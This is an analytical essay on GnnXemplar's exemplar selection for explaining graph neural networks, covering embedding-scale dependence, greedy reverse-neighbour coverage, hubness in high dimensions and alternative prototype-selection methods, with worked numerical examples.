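Suppose each embedding has two numbers and the classifier uses only the first. Three nodes in the same class have the embeddings p = (1, 0), q = (1.5, 0) and r = (1, 0.4). The nearest node to p is r, at a distance of 0.4, while q is 0.5 away. Multiplying the second number in every embedding by three moves r to (1, 1.2), which is 1.2 away from p, so q is now the nearest node to p. No prediction changes, because the classifier does not use the second number.

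With two more nodes in the class, s = (1, 0.5) and t = (1.6, 0), the exemplar changes as well.

| Node | Original embedding | Nearest node before tripling | Nearest node after tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | (1, 0) | r | q |
| q | (1.5, 0) | t | t |
| r | (1, 0.4) | s | s |
| s | (1, 0.5) | r | r |
| t | (1.6, 0) | q | q |

Before the change, r is the nearest neighbour of two nodes, and no other node is the nearest neighbour of more than one. After the change, q is the only node that is the nearest neighbour of two. A method that picks the node that is most often a nearest neighbour would therefore choose r from the first network and q from the second.

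The same thing can happen in any network whose final layer is linear. Let h be a node's embedding and V the table of weights that turns it into class scores, so that the scores are Vh. Let M be any invertible matrix, meaning that another matrix, M⁻¹, undoes its effect. Then:

(V M⁻¹)(M h) = V h

Replacing a network's embeddings h with Mh and its final weights V with VM⁻¹, where M is an invertible matrix, does not change its scores for any input. Each node keeps the same nearest neighbours in embedding space if M only rotates the embeddings or scales them all equally, but its neighbours can change if M stretches some directions more than others.

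Tripling one coordinate does not require a different kind of network. Since ReLU(3x) = 3 × ReLU(x), we only need to triple the weights that produce the coordinate and divide the weights that use it by three. Other choices of M may need an extra linear step before the final layer.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tried this on two trained image classifiers. Cain transformed the last hidden layer of each network, applied the inverse to the final weights, and confirmed that every prediction stayed the same. Cain then compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after, using cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which ignores their lengths). On average, 72 per cent of the images that appeared on either list appeared on both, which corresponds to replacing one or two of the ten neighbours. The experiment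 did not involve graphs or choosing exemplars, and an exemplar that many nodes have as a neighbour might still be chosen after a few such replacements.

Still, the algebra is enough to show that a network's predictions, even for every possible graph, do not determine which nodes GnnXemplar would choose as exemplars.

### The embedding that training produced

One reply is that a post-hoc explanation is supposed to be about a particular trained network, which has only one embedding, so it does not matter that a different network could make the same predictions with other embeddings.

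Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, analysed simple linear models and showed that cosine similarities between learned embeddings can be arbitrary. In some of these models the similarities are not unique, and in others they depend on regularization, a penalty that training adds to discourage certain solutions. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues that the problem comes from training that leaves the angles between embeddings unconstrained, and that forcing every embedding to have length 1 removes the freedom to rescale. This helps only if the network itself uses embeddings of length 1, because rescaling the vectors after training would not undo any earlier stretching of the embedding space.

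Armgaan and colleagues trained their networks with weight decay, a form of regularization that penalises the sum of the squared weights. Let a be the sum of the squared weights that produce one coordinate, and b the sum of the squared weights that use it. Multiplying the coordinate by c, and adjusting the weights to keep the predictions the same, changes this part of the penalty from a + b to:

c²a + b/c²

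This is smallest when the two terms are equal, so weight decay favours one particular scale. If the classifier does not use a coordinate, b is zero and the coordinate shrinks towards zero during long training. In the five-node example, weight decay would gradually remove the second number. This supports the reply, because coordinates that the classifier hardly uses get less influence. But the penalty depends only on the size of the weights, so the resulting distances may not match anyone's idea of which nodes are alike.

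Using the actual embedding keeps all the detail the network has computed about a node, and anyone with the trained weights can reproduce the distances. But the exemplars then partly reflect how the network happens to store its results, and retraining it would give a different embedding.

A network also has several layers, and Armgaan and colleagues refer to "the GNN embedding" without saying which layer they mean. In Kipf and Welling's design, the last round of message passing produces the class scores directly. For a three-layer network of this kind on ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph with 40 subjects, "the embedding" could be the 256 numbers in the last hidden layer or the 40 class scores. The hidden layer draws on papers up to two links away, and the scores draw on papers up to three. Exemplars chosen using the hidden layer would therefore miss part of what determines the prediction.

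### Distances that do not depend on the scale

Another reply is to use a distance that rescaling cannot change. Cain suggests whitening, which transforms the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. Two networks related by a matrix M then give the same distances. But whitening also gives equal influence to directions the classifier ignores, so it can enlarge differences that don't affect any prediction.

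Measuring distance on the class scores avoids this problem, because M leaves the scores unchanged and differences that do not affect the scores do not count toward the distance. The method should first subtract a node's average score from each of its scores, since adding the same number to all of them does not change the probabilities that softmax produces.

However, class scores contain much less detail. In the five-node example, p, r and s have the same score, so they become indistinguishable. On a two-class graph such as Questions, the adjustment leaves only one number per node, which measures how strongly the network favours one class over the other. Two users would count as neighbours because the network is about equally confident in both predictions, even if one prediction came from the user's profile and the other from the user's contacts. Exemplars would then represent levels of confidence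 instead of the different kinds of node in a class, as intended.

Gradients offer a way to combine the scores with the embedding. For a linear classifier, the cosine similarity between the gradients of two examples is:

cosine similarity of their errors × cosine similarity of their inputs

Here an example's error is its predicted class probabilities minus the correct answer, which is written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first factor tends to be high for examples of the same class. For a network's final layer, the inputs are the embeddings.

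The second factor still changes when the embeddings are stretched. For p and r, it falls from 0.93 to 0.64 when the second coordinate is tripled. The first factor is also of little use to GnnXemplar. If there are two classes and the predicted class serves as the correct answer, the errors of all nodes in a class point in the same direction, so the factor is always 1. At the final layer, gradient similarity then reduces to the cosine similarity of the embeddings.

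### Tests of similarity measures

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared 14 measures of similarity for explaining a prediction by showing a similar training example. They used six datasets of images, text and tables, with logistic regression and neural networks as the models. They gave the measures three tests, which they regarded as minimal requirements:

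- **Model randomization:** rank the training examples by similarity to a test input, first with the trained model and then with one whose weights are random. The two rankings should have little in common.
- **Identical class:** the most similar training example should belong to the class that the model predicts for the test input.
- **Identical subclass:** randomly merge the original classes into two large ones and train a model to tell these two apart. The most similar training example should still come from the same original class as the test input.

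The table gives average success rates for five of the measures.

| Measure | Model randomization | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw input | failed | 62% | 64% |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | passed | 88% | 63% |
| Cosine similarity, last hidden layer | passed | 89% | 64% |
| Influence function | passed | 37% | 31% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | passed | 99.6% | 75% |

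Raw-input distance automatically fails the first test because it does not depend on the model. The influence function, which estimates how much removing a training example would increase the error on the test input, did badly on the other two tests. It kept selecting the same few training examples with very large gradients, regardless of the test input's class. Hanawa and colleagues recommended the cosine similarity of gradients, which avoids this problem because it does not depend on the size of the gradients.

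The subclass test comes closest to what GnnXemplar needs, because it checks whether a measure can distinguish different kinds of example within a class. On this test, Euclidean distance in the last hidden layer did no better than Euclidean distance in the raw input. This is a reason for caution about using the last layer, although none of the data were graphs and the results varied widely between datasets.

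A faithful measure can still score low on the subclass test. If a network treats cats and frogs alike because it only has to recognise animals, a faithful measure should treat them alike too. Hanawa and colleagues checked that their networks captured the subclasses, but a network can use a distinction in its early layers and lose it by the last one. They intended this test and the identical-class test to measure whether people would find an explanation convincing, and only the randomization test to measure faithfulness.

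The randomization test is a weak test of faithfulness. It checks that models that work differently give different neighbours, but not that models with identical predictions give the same ones. For example, Euclidean distance in the last hidden layer passes the test, but tripling one coordinate of that layer can change the neighbours it finds, even if the output weights are adjusted to keep every prediction the same.

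Like ProtGNN's similarity scores, even a good distance measure does not show what makes two nodes close. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) argues that people are unlikely to accept a similar case as an explanation unless they understand what makes it similar. Negishi and colleagues addressed this for whole graphs by approximating a network's embedding distance with a simpler one, a weighted sum of the differences in how often each small pattern of nodes occurs in two graphs. The fitted weights show which patterns matter, and only a small number of patterns determined the distance. Like GraphTrail, however, the method requires node features from a finite set of categories, which rules out many of the graphs that Armgaan and colleagues used.

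## Choosing nodes by reverse nearest-neighbour coverage

GnnXemplar takes its procedure for choosing exemplars almost unchanged from Bonsai, which had a different purpose. The procedure favours nodes that are near neighbours of many others and avoids choosing two that represent the same group.

### From Bonsai to GnnXemplar

To shrink a training graph with Bonsai, Gupta and colleagues set a limit in bytes, choose exemplars until they reach it, and train a new network on what they kept. A node's embedding depends on its whole computation tree, so Bonsai also keeps every node within L hops of an exemplar. It then uses a version of PageRank to remove the surrounding nodes that matter least to the exemplars, and fills the freed space with more exemplars. On Cora, a network trained on a graph 0.5 per cent of the original size reached 84.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 88.6 per cent with the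 full graph. On ogbn-arxiv, accuracy fell further, from 69.0 to 58.5 per cent.

GnnXemplar replaces the Weisfeiler-Lehman embedding with the trained network's embedding, and compares each node only with others in the same predicted class. It omits the PageRank step because its exemplars aren't used to train a network.

The new purpose makes the choice of exemplars harder to test. If Bonsai selects poor exemplars, the network trained on its small graph will be inaccurate. Armgaan and colleagues, however, score the rules that a language model writes from the exemplars, so a low score could result from poor exemplars or poor rules.

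### Neighbours, reverse neighbours and coverage

In GnnXemplar, a node's k nearest neighbours are the k training nodes with the closest embeddings among those that share its predicted class. The method therefore groups a misclassified node by the class the network gave it, which is appropriate for explaining the network.

The reverse k-nearest neighbours of a node v are all the training nodes that have v among their own k nearest neighbours. Every node has k nearest neighbours if its class is large enough, but it can have any number of reverse neighbours, including none. Armgaan and colleagues use them to define two scores:

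representative power of v = (number of reverse k-nearest neighbours of v) / (number of training nodes in v's predicted class)

coverage of a set of exemplars = (number of training nodes that are reverse k-nearest neighbours of at least one exemplar) / (number of all training nodes)

Representative power is a fraction of the node's class, while coverage is a fraction of the whole training set. If a node has 3 reverse neighbours in a class of 7, and the training set has 70 nodes, its representative power is 0.43 but the coverage of that node alone is 0.04. This does not affect which node ranks first within a class, but it can matter when classes differ in size. In the Questions dataset, 97 per cent of users belong to one class, so exemplars for that class alone could bring coverage to 95 per cent. An algorithm that stopped there might never choose an exemplar for the other class. Selecting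 exemplars separately for each class, and dividing by class size, would prevent this. The published algorithm runs over all training nodes at once, although Armgaan and colleagues did obtain at least one exemplar for the smaller class.

The selection is greedy. It starts with no exemplars and repeatedly adds the node that increases coverage most.

### A worked example

Suppose seven nodes belong to one class, their embeddings are single numbers, and k is 2.

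| Node | Embedding | Two nearest neighbours | Reverse neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | b, c | b, c |
| b | 1 | a, c | a, c |
| c | 2.1 | b, a | a, b |
| d | 5 | e, f | e, f |
| e | 6 | d, f | d, f, g |
| f | 7.1 | e, d | d, e, g |
| g | 20 | f, e | none |

Nodes e and f have the most reverse neighbours, with three each. Suppose the algorithm picks e first, which covers d, f and g. Picking f next would add only e, while picking a, b or c would add two nodes. If the algorithm picks b, which covers a and c, the two exemplars cover five of the seven nodes, the most any pair can cover.

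The two uncovered nodes are b and e, the exemplars themselves. The published definition does not specify whether a node can be its own neighbour, but by the usual convention it cannot, so an exemplar does not cover itself. Covering b requires adding a or c as an exemplar, and covering e requires adding d or f, but these would be near-duplicates of the first two. With a 95 per cent target, this hardly matters in a large class, because a few uncovered exemplars fit within the remaining 5 per cent, but a class of 20 nodes can have only one uncovered node. A node alone in its predicted class, like paper D in the four-paper graph, has no neighbours, so no exemplar can cover it.

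Node g also counts as covered by e, even though they are 14 apart and no two of the other nodes are more than 7.1 apart. Every node has two nearest neighbours, however far away they are, so coverage cannot show that g is unlike the rest. The outlier even affects the choice of exemplar, since d, e and f would tie without it. Someone using the explanation might be especially interested in an unusual node like g, but high coverage would suggest that e already represents it.

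Armgaan and colleagues' formal definition of an exemplar includes a maximum distance, but their selection procedure never sets one. They expect the neighbour relation to limit the distance automatically, which it does not do for g.

An earlier method, CRS, avoids both problems. Hlaváč, Kopp and Kohout describe it in *Cluster Representatives Selection in Non-Metric Spaces for Nearest Prototype Classification* (2021). It also chooses representatives greedily by reverse nearest neighbours until they cover 95 per cent of a cluster, but it marks each representative as covered and discards any link between two points that are less similar than the cluster's average pair. In the example, the average distance is 7.2, so CRS would discard both of g's links. Two representatives would then cover six of the seven nodes, and CRS would have to choose g to represent itself to reach 95 per cent.

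### Why greedy selection works

Greedy selection is effective because coverage is monotone and submodular. Monotone means that adding an exemplar never lowers coverage, which holds because nodes already covered stay covered. Submodular means that the gain from adding a particular exemplar never grows as the set grows. This holds because the gain from adding v is the number of v's reverse neighbours that are still uncovered, and adding other exemplars first can't increase that number. In the example, f would add three nodes at the start but only one after e.

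These properties limit how far greedy selection can fall short. Suppose the best possible set of b exemplars covers M nodes, and the greedy algorithm has covered G so far. At least M − G of the nodes in the best set's coverage are still uncovered. The b members of the best set cover those nodes between them, so at least one member would add (M − G)/b nodes or more. The greedy algorithm picks the node with the largest gain, so its next choice adds at least as many:

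M − (new G) ≤ (1 − 1/b) × (M − G)

The gap starts at M and shrinks by at least this factor with each choice. After b choices it is at most (1 − 1/b)ᵇ × M, which is always less than M/e, where e is about 2.718. The greedy algorithm therefore covers at least 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent, of what the best set of the same size would cover. The guarantee is stronger for small sets, at 75 per cent for two exemplars. If the algorithm estimates the reverse neighbours from a sample of nodes, a similar guarantee holds with a small allowance for error.

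### Is the best set hard to find?

Armgaan and colleagues, following Gupta and colleagues, prove that finding the best set of b exemplars is NP-hard by showing that a fast method for it would also solve set cover, a standard hard problem. Set cover asks whether some b sets from a given list together contain every element. The proof creates one node for each element and one for each set, and makes each set's node a nearest neighbour of its elements' nodes. Choosing b exemplars that cover all the element nodes is then the same as choosing b sets that contain all the elements.

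However, the proof assumes this neighbour relation without constructing embeddings that have it. An element in set cover can belong to any number of sets, whereas a node has exactly k nearest neighbours. The nodes that represent sets also have nearest neighbours, and coverage counts these set nodes too.

The proof can probably be repaired. Set cover is still NP-hard when every element belongs to exactly k sets, for any k of at least two. With as many dimensions as points, one can also place all the points at almost equal distances and then move chosen pairs slightly closer. But a trained network's embedding might have only 64 dimensions, and this construction would not settle whether the problem is hard in so few dimensions. The gap matters little in practice, because the greedy guarantee does not depend on the problem being hard.

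### Stopping at 95 per cent

The 63 per cent guarantee assumes a fixed number of exemplars. In their experiments, Armgaan and colleagues set k to 5 and, rather than fixing the number of exemplars, added them until coverage reached 95 per cent. With a coverage target, the greedy algorithm should be judged by how many more exemplars it uses than the minimum needed.

Let T be the number of nodes to cover, and m the smallest number of exemplars that could cover them. By the same argument as before, each greedy choice reduces the shortfall by a factor of at least 1 − 1/m. After about m × ln(T/m) choices, the shortfall is at most m nodes. Each further choice covers at least one more node, so the total is at most about:

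m × (1 + ln(T/m))

Since m exemplars can cover T nodes, T/m is at most the largest number of reverse neighbours that any node has. If that number is 50, the greedy algorithm might choose up to 4.9 times as many exemplars as necessary. This is the standard logarithmic guarantee for set cover. It describes the worst case, and greedy selection often does much better. In the worked example, covering 95 per cent of the seven nodes means covering all seven, which the greedy algorithm does with four exemplars, the fewest possible.

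### How many exemplars does 95 per cent coverage need?

A simple count gives a lower limit for any selection method. Each of the n training nodes has k nearest neighbours, so the numbers of reverse neighbours add up to k × n. In the example they add up to 14, which is 2 × 7. The average node therefore has k reverse neighbours. If no node has more than r of them, then:

number of exemplars ≥ 0.95 × n / r

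If every node had exactly five reverse neighbours, 95 per cent coverage would require at least 19 per cent of the training nodes as exemplars. That is at least four exemplars for a class of 20 and 190 for a class of 1,000. Ten exemplars can cover 95 per cent of a class of 1,000 only if they average at least 95 reverse neighbours each, 19 times the overall average.

Armgaan and colleagues do not report how many exemplars they needed, but the full rule they print for one class of Cora combines two. If that class had 20 training nodes, the two exemplars would need to cover 19 of them, which is possible if each has about twice the average number of reverse neighbours. This example is little evidence of how many exemplars the larger graphs needed.

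In one of their published prompts, a draft rule has an accuracy of 0.46031746, or 29 out of 63, on the reverse neighbours of an exemplar in Questions. This exemplar therefore seems to have at least 63 reverse neighbours, more than 12 times the average for k = 5, unless the prompt came from a run with a larger k.

Hlaváč and colleagues reported what share of the points CRS kept in datasets of newsgroup posts, clothing images and computers in a private network. The share was between 7 and 15 per cent at k = 10, and about 5 per cent at k = 15. Selections of that size would be acceptable for a classifier, which only needs fewer points to compare each new case with, but much too large for explaining a big graph, where every exemplar gets its own rule.

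### Hubs

A hub is a point that appears in unusually many other points' nearest-neighbour lists. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) call the number of lists a point appears in its k-occurrence, which equals its number of reverse neighbours. They generated 10,000 random points with independent, normally distributed coordinates and counted how many times each point appeared in the others' lists of five nearest neighbours (k = 5). The counts were spread fairly evenly around 5 in three dimensions, but in 100 dimensions a few points appeared in hundreds of lists. The skewness of the counts, which is zero for a symmetrical distribution, rose from 0.1 in three dimensions to 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

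Large hubs cannot occur in one dimension. At most k points on each side of a point can have it among their k nearest neighbours, because any point further out has at least k others closer to it. So no node in the worked example could have more than four reverse neighbours. Criteo AI Lab's *On Nearest Neighbors and Hubs in High-Dimensional Data* describes a similar limit in two dimensions. The limit rises steeply with the number of dimensions. For k = 1, it is 2 on a line, 6 in a plane, 12 in three dimensions and 196,560 in 24 dimensions.

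A higher limit makes hubs possible, but something else must make certain points popular. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, explain this with normally distributed data. In many dimensions, the lines from the centre of the data to two random points are almost at right angles, so Pythagoras' theorem gives:

(distance from x to y)² ≈ (distance from x to the centre)² + (distance from y to the centre)²

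In high dimensions, a point closer to the centre is closer to almost every other point. In 100 dimensions, for example, a typical point is about 10 units from the centre, and two typical points are about 14.1 apart. A point only 8 units from the centre is about 12.8 from a typical point. That is just 9 per cent closer, but the distances vary so little that the central point appears in many more nearest-neighbour lists. Removing these hubs makes the next most central points hubs instead.

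Across 50 real datasets, Radovanović and colleagues found that the skewness of the reverse-neighbour counts correlated more strongly with intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary, than with the total number of dimensions (rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.62). A network may use 64 numbers per embedding, but nodes of the same class might vary in only a few directions. Armgaan and colleagues do not report the intrinsic dimension of their embeddings or how unevenly the reverse neighbours are distributed.

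Embeddings from other kinds of network do have hubs. Salvy and colleagues examined 17 combinations of dataset and embedding, 16 for images and one for music, with k = 5. The most popular 1 per cent of points appeared in 4 to 17 times as many nearest-neighbour lists as the average point, and 9 to 31 per cent of points appeared in none. Even in the most extreme case, the top 1 per cent had an average of 83 reverse neighbours each, so they could cover at most 83 per cent of the data. Reaching 95 per cent coverage would therefore take more than 1 per cent of the points in all 17 cases. If GNN embeddings are similar, covering 95 per cent of 50,000 training nodes would take more than 500 exemplars.

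### When is a hub typical of its class?

Some evidence suggests that hubs make good exemplars. Real data usually form clusters, and Radovanović and colleagues found that hubs tend to be near the centre of their own cluster. In one set of handwritten digits, the correlation between a point's k-occurrence and its distance from the nearest cluster centre was −0.69, compared with −0.11 for its distance from the centre of the whole dataset. They chose the number of clusters that made the first correlation strongest, so it somewhat overstates the relationship. Still, a node near the centre of its cluster has roughly average values for that cluster, and greedy selection can take a hub from each cluster in a class.

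A node near the centre of the data may have few other nodes close to it. Armgaan and colleagues take a high number of reverse neighbours as a sign that a node is in a dense region. This is true in the sense that normally distributed data have the most points per unit of volume at the centre, but in many dimensions the central region has so little volume that it contains almost no points. Radovanović and colleagues conclude that hubs in high-dimensional data are outliers, in the sense that very few points are as close to the centre. A hub can therefore be the nearest neighbour of many nodes without being much like any of them.

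Restricting the comparison to one class may make this worse. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (Ting, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) summarises earlier theory on nearest neighbours in high-dimensional data with well-separated clusters. In such data, distance can still be used to distinguish clusters, but points within a cluster are all almost the same distance from each other, so calling one of them the nearest means little. GnnXemplar uses only distances within a class. Its neighbour lists are informative if the class has a low intrinsic dimension or contains distinct groups. Otherwise, small differences in distance could determine which nodes appear on the lists.

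Whether a point is a hub can also depend on how distance is measured. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) includes a test on normally distributed data in increasing numbers of dimensions. The skewness of the counts rose to 11.6 with the original vectors, but only to 0.4 after every vector was scaled to length 1. The hubs in the original data were popular because of the lengths of their vectors, not their directions. The same scaling had less effect on the real embeddings in Salvy and colleagues' experiments, where it reduced the popularity of the top 1 per cent only from 8.8 to 6.0 times the average.

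Gupta and colleagues noticed that Bonsai's highest-ranked exemplars usually have densely linked neighbourhoods. This is probably because averaging over many neighbours produces a vector close to the overall average, and points near the average tend to be among the nearest neighbours of many other points. In a citation network, a survey that cites hundreds of papers could become an exemplar because its embedding is typical of the subject, even though the survey itself is not a typical paper.

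Not every hub is an artefact. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes nuisance hubs from the hubs among a language model's predictions, which are common tokens (words or parts of words) that suit the context and so are reasonable to predict often.

A simple check is to compare an exemplar's distance from its reverse neighbours with the average distance between two nodes in the class. In the worked example, that average is 7.2. Node e is within 1.1 of d and f, so it represents them well, but it is 14 away from g, almost twice the average. Another check is whether the exemplar's reverse neighbours are also its own nearest neighbours. Nodes d and f are, but g is not.

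### Correcting for hubs

Several methods reduce hubs by rescaling distances, and Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer (2019), in *scikit-hubness*, provide free software for some of them. One method that Salvy and colleagues describe uses this formula:

corrected distance = (distance from x to y) / √(μₓ × μᵧ)

Here μ is a node's average distance to its own nearest neighbours. Nodes in crowded regions have a small μ, so the correction makes them relatively more distant from other nodes. If each average in the worked example uses two neighbours, g's corrected distance is 3.3 from d and 3.7 from e. Its two nearest neighbours are now f and d, so e is no longer tied for first place. But g still has two neighbours and still counts as covered.

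Salvy and colleagues found direct evidence that such a correction can remove misleading matches. They study how well computer-generated images cover a set of real ones, counting a real image as covered if a generated image is close enough to it. One generated picture of a bedroom fell within the neighbourhoods of 64 real pictures before the correction and only four after it. Those four resembled it more, on average, than the original 64 did. Coverage by graph exemplars is a similar measure, so it could be inflated in the same way.

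However, removing hubs also makes short explanations impossible. Repeating the correction until all the averages were nearly equal reduced the top 1 per cent of points from 8.8 to 1.7 times the average number of reverse neighbours. At k = 5, 1.7 times the average is 8.5 reverse neighbours each, so 95 per cent coverage would need at least 11 per cent of the points.

Another option is to use a fixed distance instead of a fixed number of neighbours. Radovanović and colleagues note that hubs do not occur in graphs built this way. In the worked example, with a limit of 1.5, b would cover a and c, e would cover d and f, and g would remain uncovered. A fixed distance matches Armgaan and colleagues' formal definition better than their selection procedure does, but someone has to choose the limit, and a single limit may not suit both crowded and sparse parts of a class.

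### The effect of k

A larger k gives each node more reverse neighbours on average, so fewer exemplars can reach the same coverage, but each must represent a more varied group. Armgaan and colleagues tried several values of k on two graphs, WikiCS (linked Wikipedia articles about computer science) and Questions. They measured fidelity, the share of test nodes on which the finished rules agreed with the graph neural network.

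| k | WikiCS | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | not stated |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.72 | not stated |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

They suggest that too few prototypes fail to cover the class and that too many add less representative examples. The first part does not fit a procedure that always continues to 95 per cent coverage, since a small k then leads to more exemplars. At k = 1, the problem is more likely that each exemplar has only a few reverse neighbours, so the language model has little to generalise from. At k = 100, a group may be too varied for one rule to describe. In any class with 100 or fewer training nodes, every node is then a neighbour of every other, so any exemplar covers all the rest and the choice is arbitrary.

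Gupta and colleagues also usually got the best accuracy from Bonsai at k = 5, though other values did almost as well. That makes 5 a reasonable default, but neither experiment shows that it gives the most typical exemplars. Fidelity depends on the language model's rules as well as on the nodes, and raising k from 5 to 100 lowered it by only 0.09 on WikiCS and 0.06 on Questions.

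## Other ways to choose representative nodes

GnnXemplar counts how many nodes have an exemplar in their nearest-neighbour lists. Other methods have different goals, so they can choose different nodes from the same distances. They differ most in how they treat unusual nodes.

### K-medoids and farthest-point sampling

K-medoids chooses a fixed number of nodes, called medoids, to minimise the average distance from each node to its nearest medoid. Farthest-point sampling tries to minimise the largest of these distances instead. *GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) uses a version that starts with the node nearest the class average, then repeatedly adds the node farthest from all those already chosen. The resulting largest distance is at most twice the smallest possible with the same number of nodes.

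When k-medoids chooses two medoids from the seven nodes in the earlier example, a to g at 0, 1, 2.1, 5, 6, 7.1 and 20, one of them is the outlier g. The natural pair seems to be b and e, one for each cluster, but the distances to the nearest medoid then add up to 18.2, of which g accounts for 14. Choosing g and either c or d reduces the total to 15.0, even though the other six nodes then have only one medoid among them. With three medoids, k-medoids chooses b, e and g, and the total is 4.2.

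Farthest-point sampling starts with e, the node closest to the average position of 5.9. The farthest node from e is g, and the farthest from both is a. With these three, the largest gap is 2.1, between a and c. The best three, b, e and g, would leave a largest gap of 1.1, so the result is just within the guarantee.

The two methods look similar here because the class is small. Suppose there were a hundred nodes at each of the first six positions and still only one at 20. The total distance would be 434 with b and e, and 1,500 with g and either c or d, so k-medoids would choose b and e rather than the outlier g. Farthest-point sampling would still choose g second, because it doesn't consider how many nodes are at each position. In a class with ten outliers in different directions, most of its first ten choices could be outliers.

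### Covering a class with a fixed radius

Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, gave every prototype the same radius and counted a training point as covered if it lies within that radius. Their method looks for the set of prototypes with the lowest cost:

cost = points with no prototype of their own class in range + number of times a prototype covers a point of another class + λ × number of prototypes

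They usually set λ to 1 divided by the number of training points, so the last term only breaks ties. With a radius of 1.5, b and e cover every node except g. The method then adds g as a prototype, because this covers one more point, g itself, for a penalty of only 1/7. If λ were above 1, g would stay uncovered. In both cases, e does not count as covering g, although it does in GnnXemplar.

The number of prototypes also shows how varied each class is. Bien and Tibshirani tested the method on 7,291 images of handwritten digits. Their most accurate solution used seven prototypes for the 1,005 images of the digit 1 and 493 for the 1,194 images of 0. The first prototype, a 1, covered 986 of the 1s and four images of other digits. Reverse-neighbour coverage cannot show this difference, because shrinking all the distances within a class leaves every neighbour list unchanged.

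That solution had 3,372 prototypes, too many to look at, but the last 2,914 covered only themselves, so someone who wanted a summary could stop after the first 458. The radius is harder to choose. Bien and Tibshirani could set it by testing how well the prototypes classified held-out images, but good classification does not guarantee a useful explanation.

They also describe a variant in which each prototype covers a fixed number of its own nearest points, whereas a GnnXemplar exemplar covers the nodes whose nearest neighbours include it. None of the other six nodes has g among its two nearest, so under the variant only g could cover g. Hubs would have no advantage, since every prototype covers the same number of points. The drawback is that the variant needs many prototypes. If each covered itself and five others, covering 95 per cent of a class would take at least 16 per cent of its nodes.

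### Matching the distribution and showing criticisms

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argued that prototypes alone are rarely enough to convey a complex dataset. Their method, MMD-critic, chooses prototypes and then criticisms, the examples that the prototypes represent badly. Szabó (2017), in *Criticism for Interpretability*, gives the first step as choosing a limited number of points that minimise the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between two distributions. In words:

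MMD² = average similarity within the data − 2 × average similarity between data and prototypes + average similarity within the prototypes

The middle term rewards prototypes that resemble many data points, and the last term penalises prototypes that resemble each other. To find criticisms, the method looks for points where the following difference is far from zero:

difference at x = average similarity of x to the data − average similarity of x to the prototypes

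If similarity is e^(−distance), the best two prototypes for the seven nodes are b and e. The difference is then 0.14 at g and at most 0.04 at the remaining nodes, so g is the first criticism. A reader would see two typical nodes and a separate warning that they do not represent g.

| Method | Two choices | Three choices | What happens to g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-neighbour coverage, k = 2 | b, e | b, e and one of a, c, d or f | counts as covered by e |
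| K-medoids | g and either c or d | b, e, g | becomes a medoid |
| Farthest-point sampling | e, g | e, g, a | second choice |
| Fixed radius of 1.5 | b, e | b, e, g | represents only itself |
| MMD-critic | b, e | b, e, g | first criticism if there are two prototypes |

In large classes, criticisms are more likely to come from groups of similar nodes without a prototype than from lone outliers. In a class of 1,000 nodes, a node with nothing near it would have a difference of only 0.001, because its similarity to itself is averaged over all 1,000 nodes. A node in a group of 50 similar nodes without a prototype could reach 0.05. Such groups are probably also more useful to know about than lone outliers.

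Kim and colleagues report a pilot study in which prototypes and criticisms together helped people understand and reason about data. GnnXemplar has no equivalent of a criticism. A simple addition would be to show a few of the nodes farthest from the exemplar that covers them.

### Does careful choice improve the explanation?

Armgaan and colleagues tested their selection method by replacing GnnXemplar's exemplars with the same number of random nodes from each class. The fidelity of the final rules fell noticeably.

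This shows that selection matters to the method as a whole, but the chosen nodes may help because they have more reverse neighbours, not because they are more typical. The language model writes each rule from a sample of the exemplar's reverse neighbours. At k = 5, a random node has only five of these on average, whereas greedy selection looks for nodes with many. If the rest of the procedure stayed the same, the language model had far fewer nodes to draw on when the exemplars were random. A fairer comparison would assign every training node to its nearest random exemplar, so that both methods supplied groups of similar size.

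Sahoo and Mishra compared farthest-point sampling with random choice in GRAFT, which produces a different kind of explanation. GRAFT chooses 10 nodes from each class and estimates how much each input feature contributed to each node's class score. It then averages the sizes of these contributions over the 10 nodes and lists the features with the highest averages. A language model can turn the list into a written rule, but the comparison used only the lists.

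Sahoo and Mishra measured how much accuracy the network retained when given only the top 20 features for each class. They also measured how well five random draws agreed, using the Jaccard overlap, the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

| Graph | Fidelity, farthest-point | Fidelity, random | Overlap between random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
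| Cora | 0.756 | 0.776 | 0.19 |
| CiteSeer | 0.533 | 0.563 | 0.12 |
| Wisconsin (university web pages) | 0.272 | 0.320 | 0.43 |

Random choice scored slightly higher on all three graphs. The test used one trained network per graph, so this is weak evidence that random choice is better, but it does not support the idea that spreading the nodes out improves fidelity.

Random choice may have done better because it gives an unbiased estimate of the class average, while farthest-point sampling favours unusual nodes. In the seven-node example, if a feature's contribution equals the node's position, the true average is 5.9, but the average over e, g and a is 8.7. Sahoo and Mishra suggest instead that random choice averages over more nodes, but this is less likely because both methods seem to have used 10 per class.

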